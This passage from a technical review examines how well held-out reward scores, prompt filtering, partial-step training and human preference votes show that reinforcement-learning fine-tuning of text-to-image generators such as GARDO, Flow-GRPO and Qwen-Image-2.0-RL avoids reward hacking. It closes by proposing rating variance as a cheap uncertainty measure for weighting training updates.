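He and colleagues report scores on five "unseen" rewards, which the generator was not directly trained to raise. However, GARDO uses two of them, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, to choose which images to penalise, so good results on those two are partly built into the method. The other three, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv3, provide better evidence.

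A reward model that wasn't used in training may still favour the same features as the one that was. Lee and colleagues evaluated Flow-GRPO's public checkpoint trained on PickScore. Compared with the original generator, its HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.283 to 0.321, its ImageReward score from 0.91 to 1.31 and its aesthetic score from 5.38 to 5.91. People may well like the new images better, but the scores could also have risen because all these models learned from human judgements of pictures and exaggerate the same preference, say for vivid colours. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its text, fell slightly, from 0.284 to 0.280.

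This limits the evidence for both SURE-REFL and GARDO. A fall in HPSv3 shows that something has gone wrong, but a steady score doesn't rule out duplicated limbs, which an earlier version, HPS, barely detected in Hong and colleagues' test. GARDO's quality scores come from DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories, and He and colleagues didn't sort these by how familiar they were to any reward model. An average over these prompts can stay level while images for a few unusual ones get worse.

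### Safeguards in a large 2026 system

*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes weighting rewards for text-to-image generation by type of prompt, and it describes no estimate of reward uncertainty. The team fine-tuned vision-language models to give three separate rewards, for matching the prompt, for aesthetics and for portraits. A request for lettering, for example, puts more weight on matching the prompt.

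They also removed prompts for which the original generator's images all got similar rewards. Sun and colleagues recommend this as one remedy for illusory advantages, but the filter uses only the combined reward, while training divides each of the three rewards by its own spread within the group. If a prompt's images differ a lot in aesthetics but hardly at all in how well they match the prompt, the prompt passes the filter, and training still turns tiny differences in the matching reward into full-sized advantages. The filter also keeps prompts on which a reward model is confidently wrong, because their scores are spread widely.

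As a further safeguard, Xu and colleagues trained on only some of the denoising steps, mainly early ones that settle the overall layout. When they trained on all 40, reward hacking degraded the images within a few iterations. Finally, they trained separate generators for creating and editing images and taught a single model to imitate both.

In public comparisons where people chose between anonymous images, the final model was rated 1193 for text-to-image generation, up from 1115 for the original. Under the usual Elo formula, the final model would win about 61% of comparisons with the original. Votes from people are stronger evidence than scores from another reward model, but we can't tell from them which safeguard was responsible for the improvement.

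The Qwen reward models assign probabilities to the ratings 1 to 5 and return the average. The variance of the rating is a simple measure of uncertainty that these probabilities already provide, but training doesn't use it. A model returns a score of 3 whether it assigns all the probability to 3 or splits it equally between 1 and 5, but the variance is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second. Using this variance to weight updates would add almost no computation. Like any learned variance, it would first need to be checked against human ratings on prompts outside the reward models' training data.
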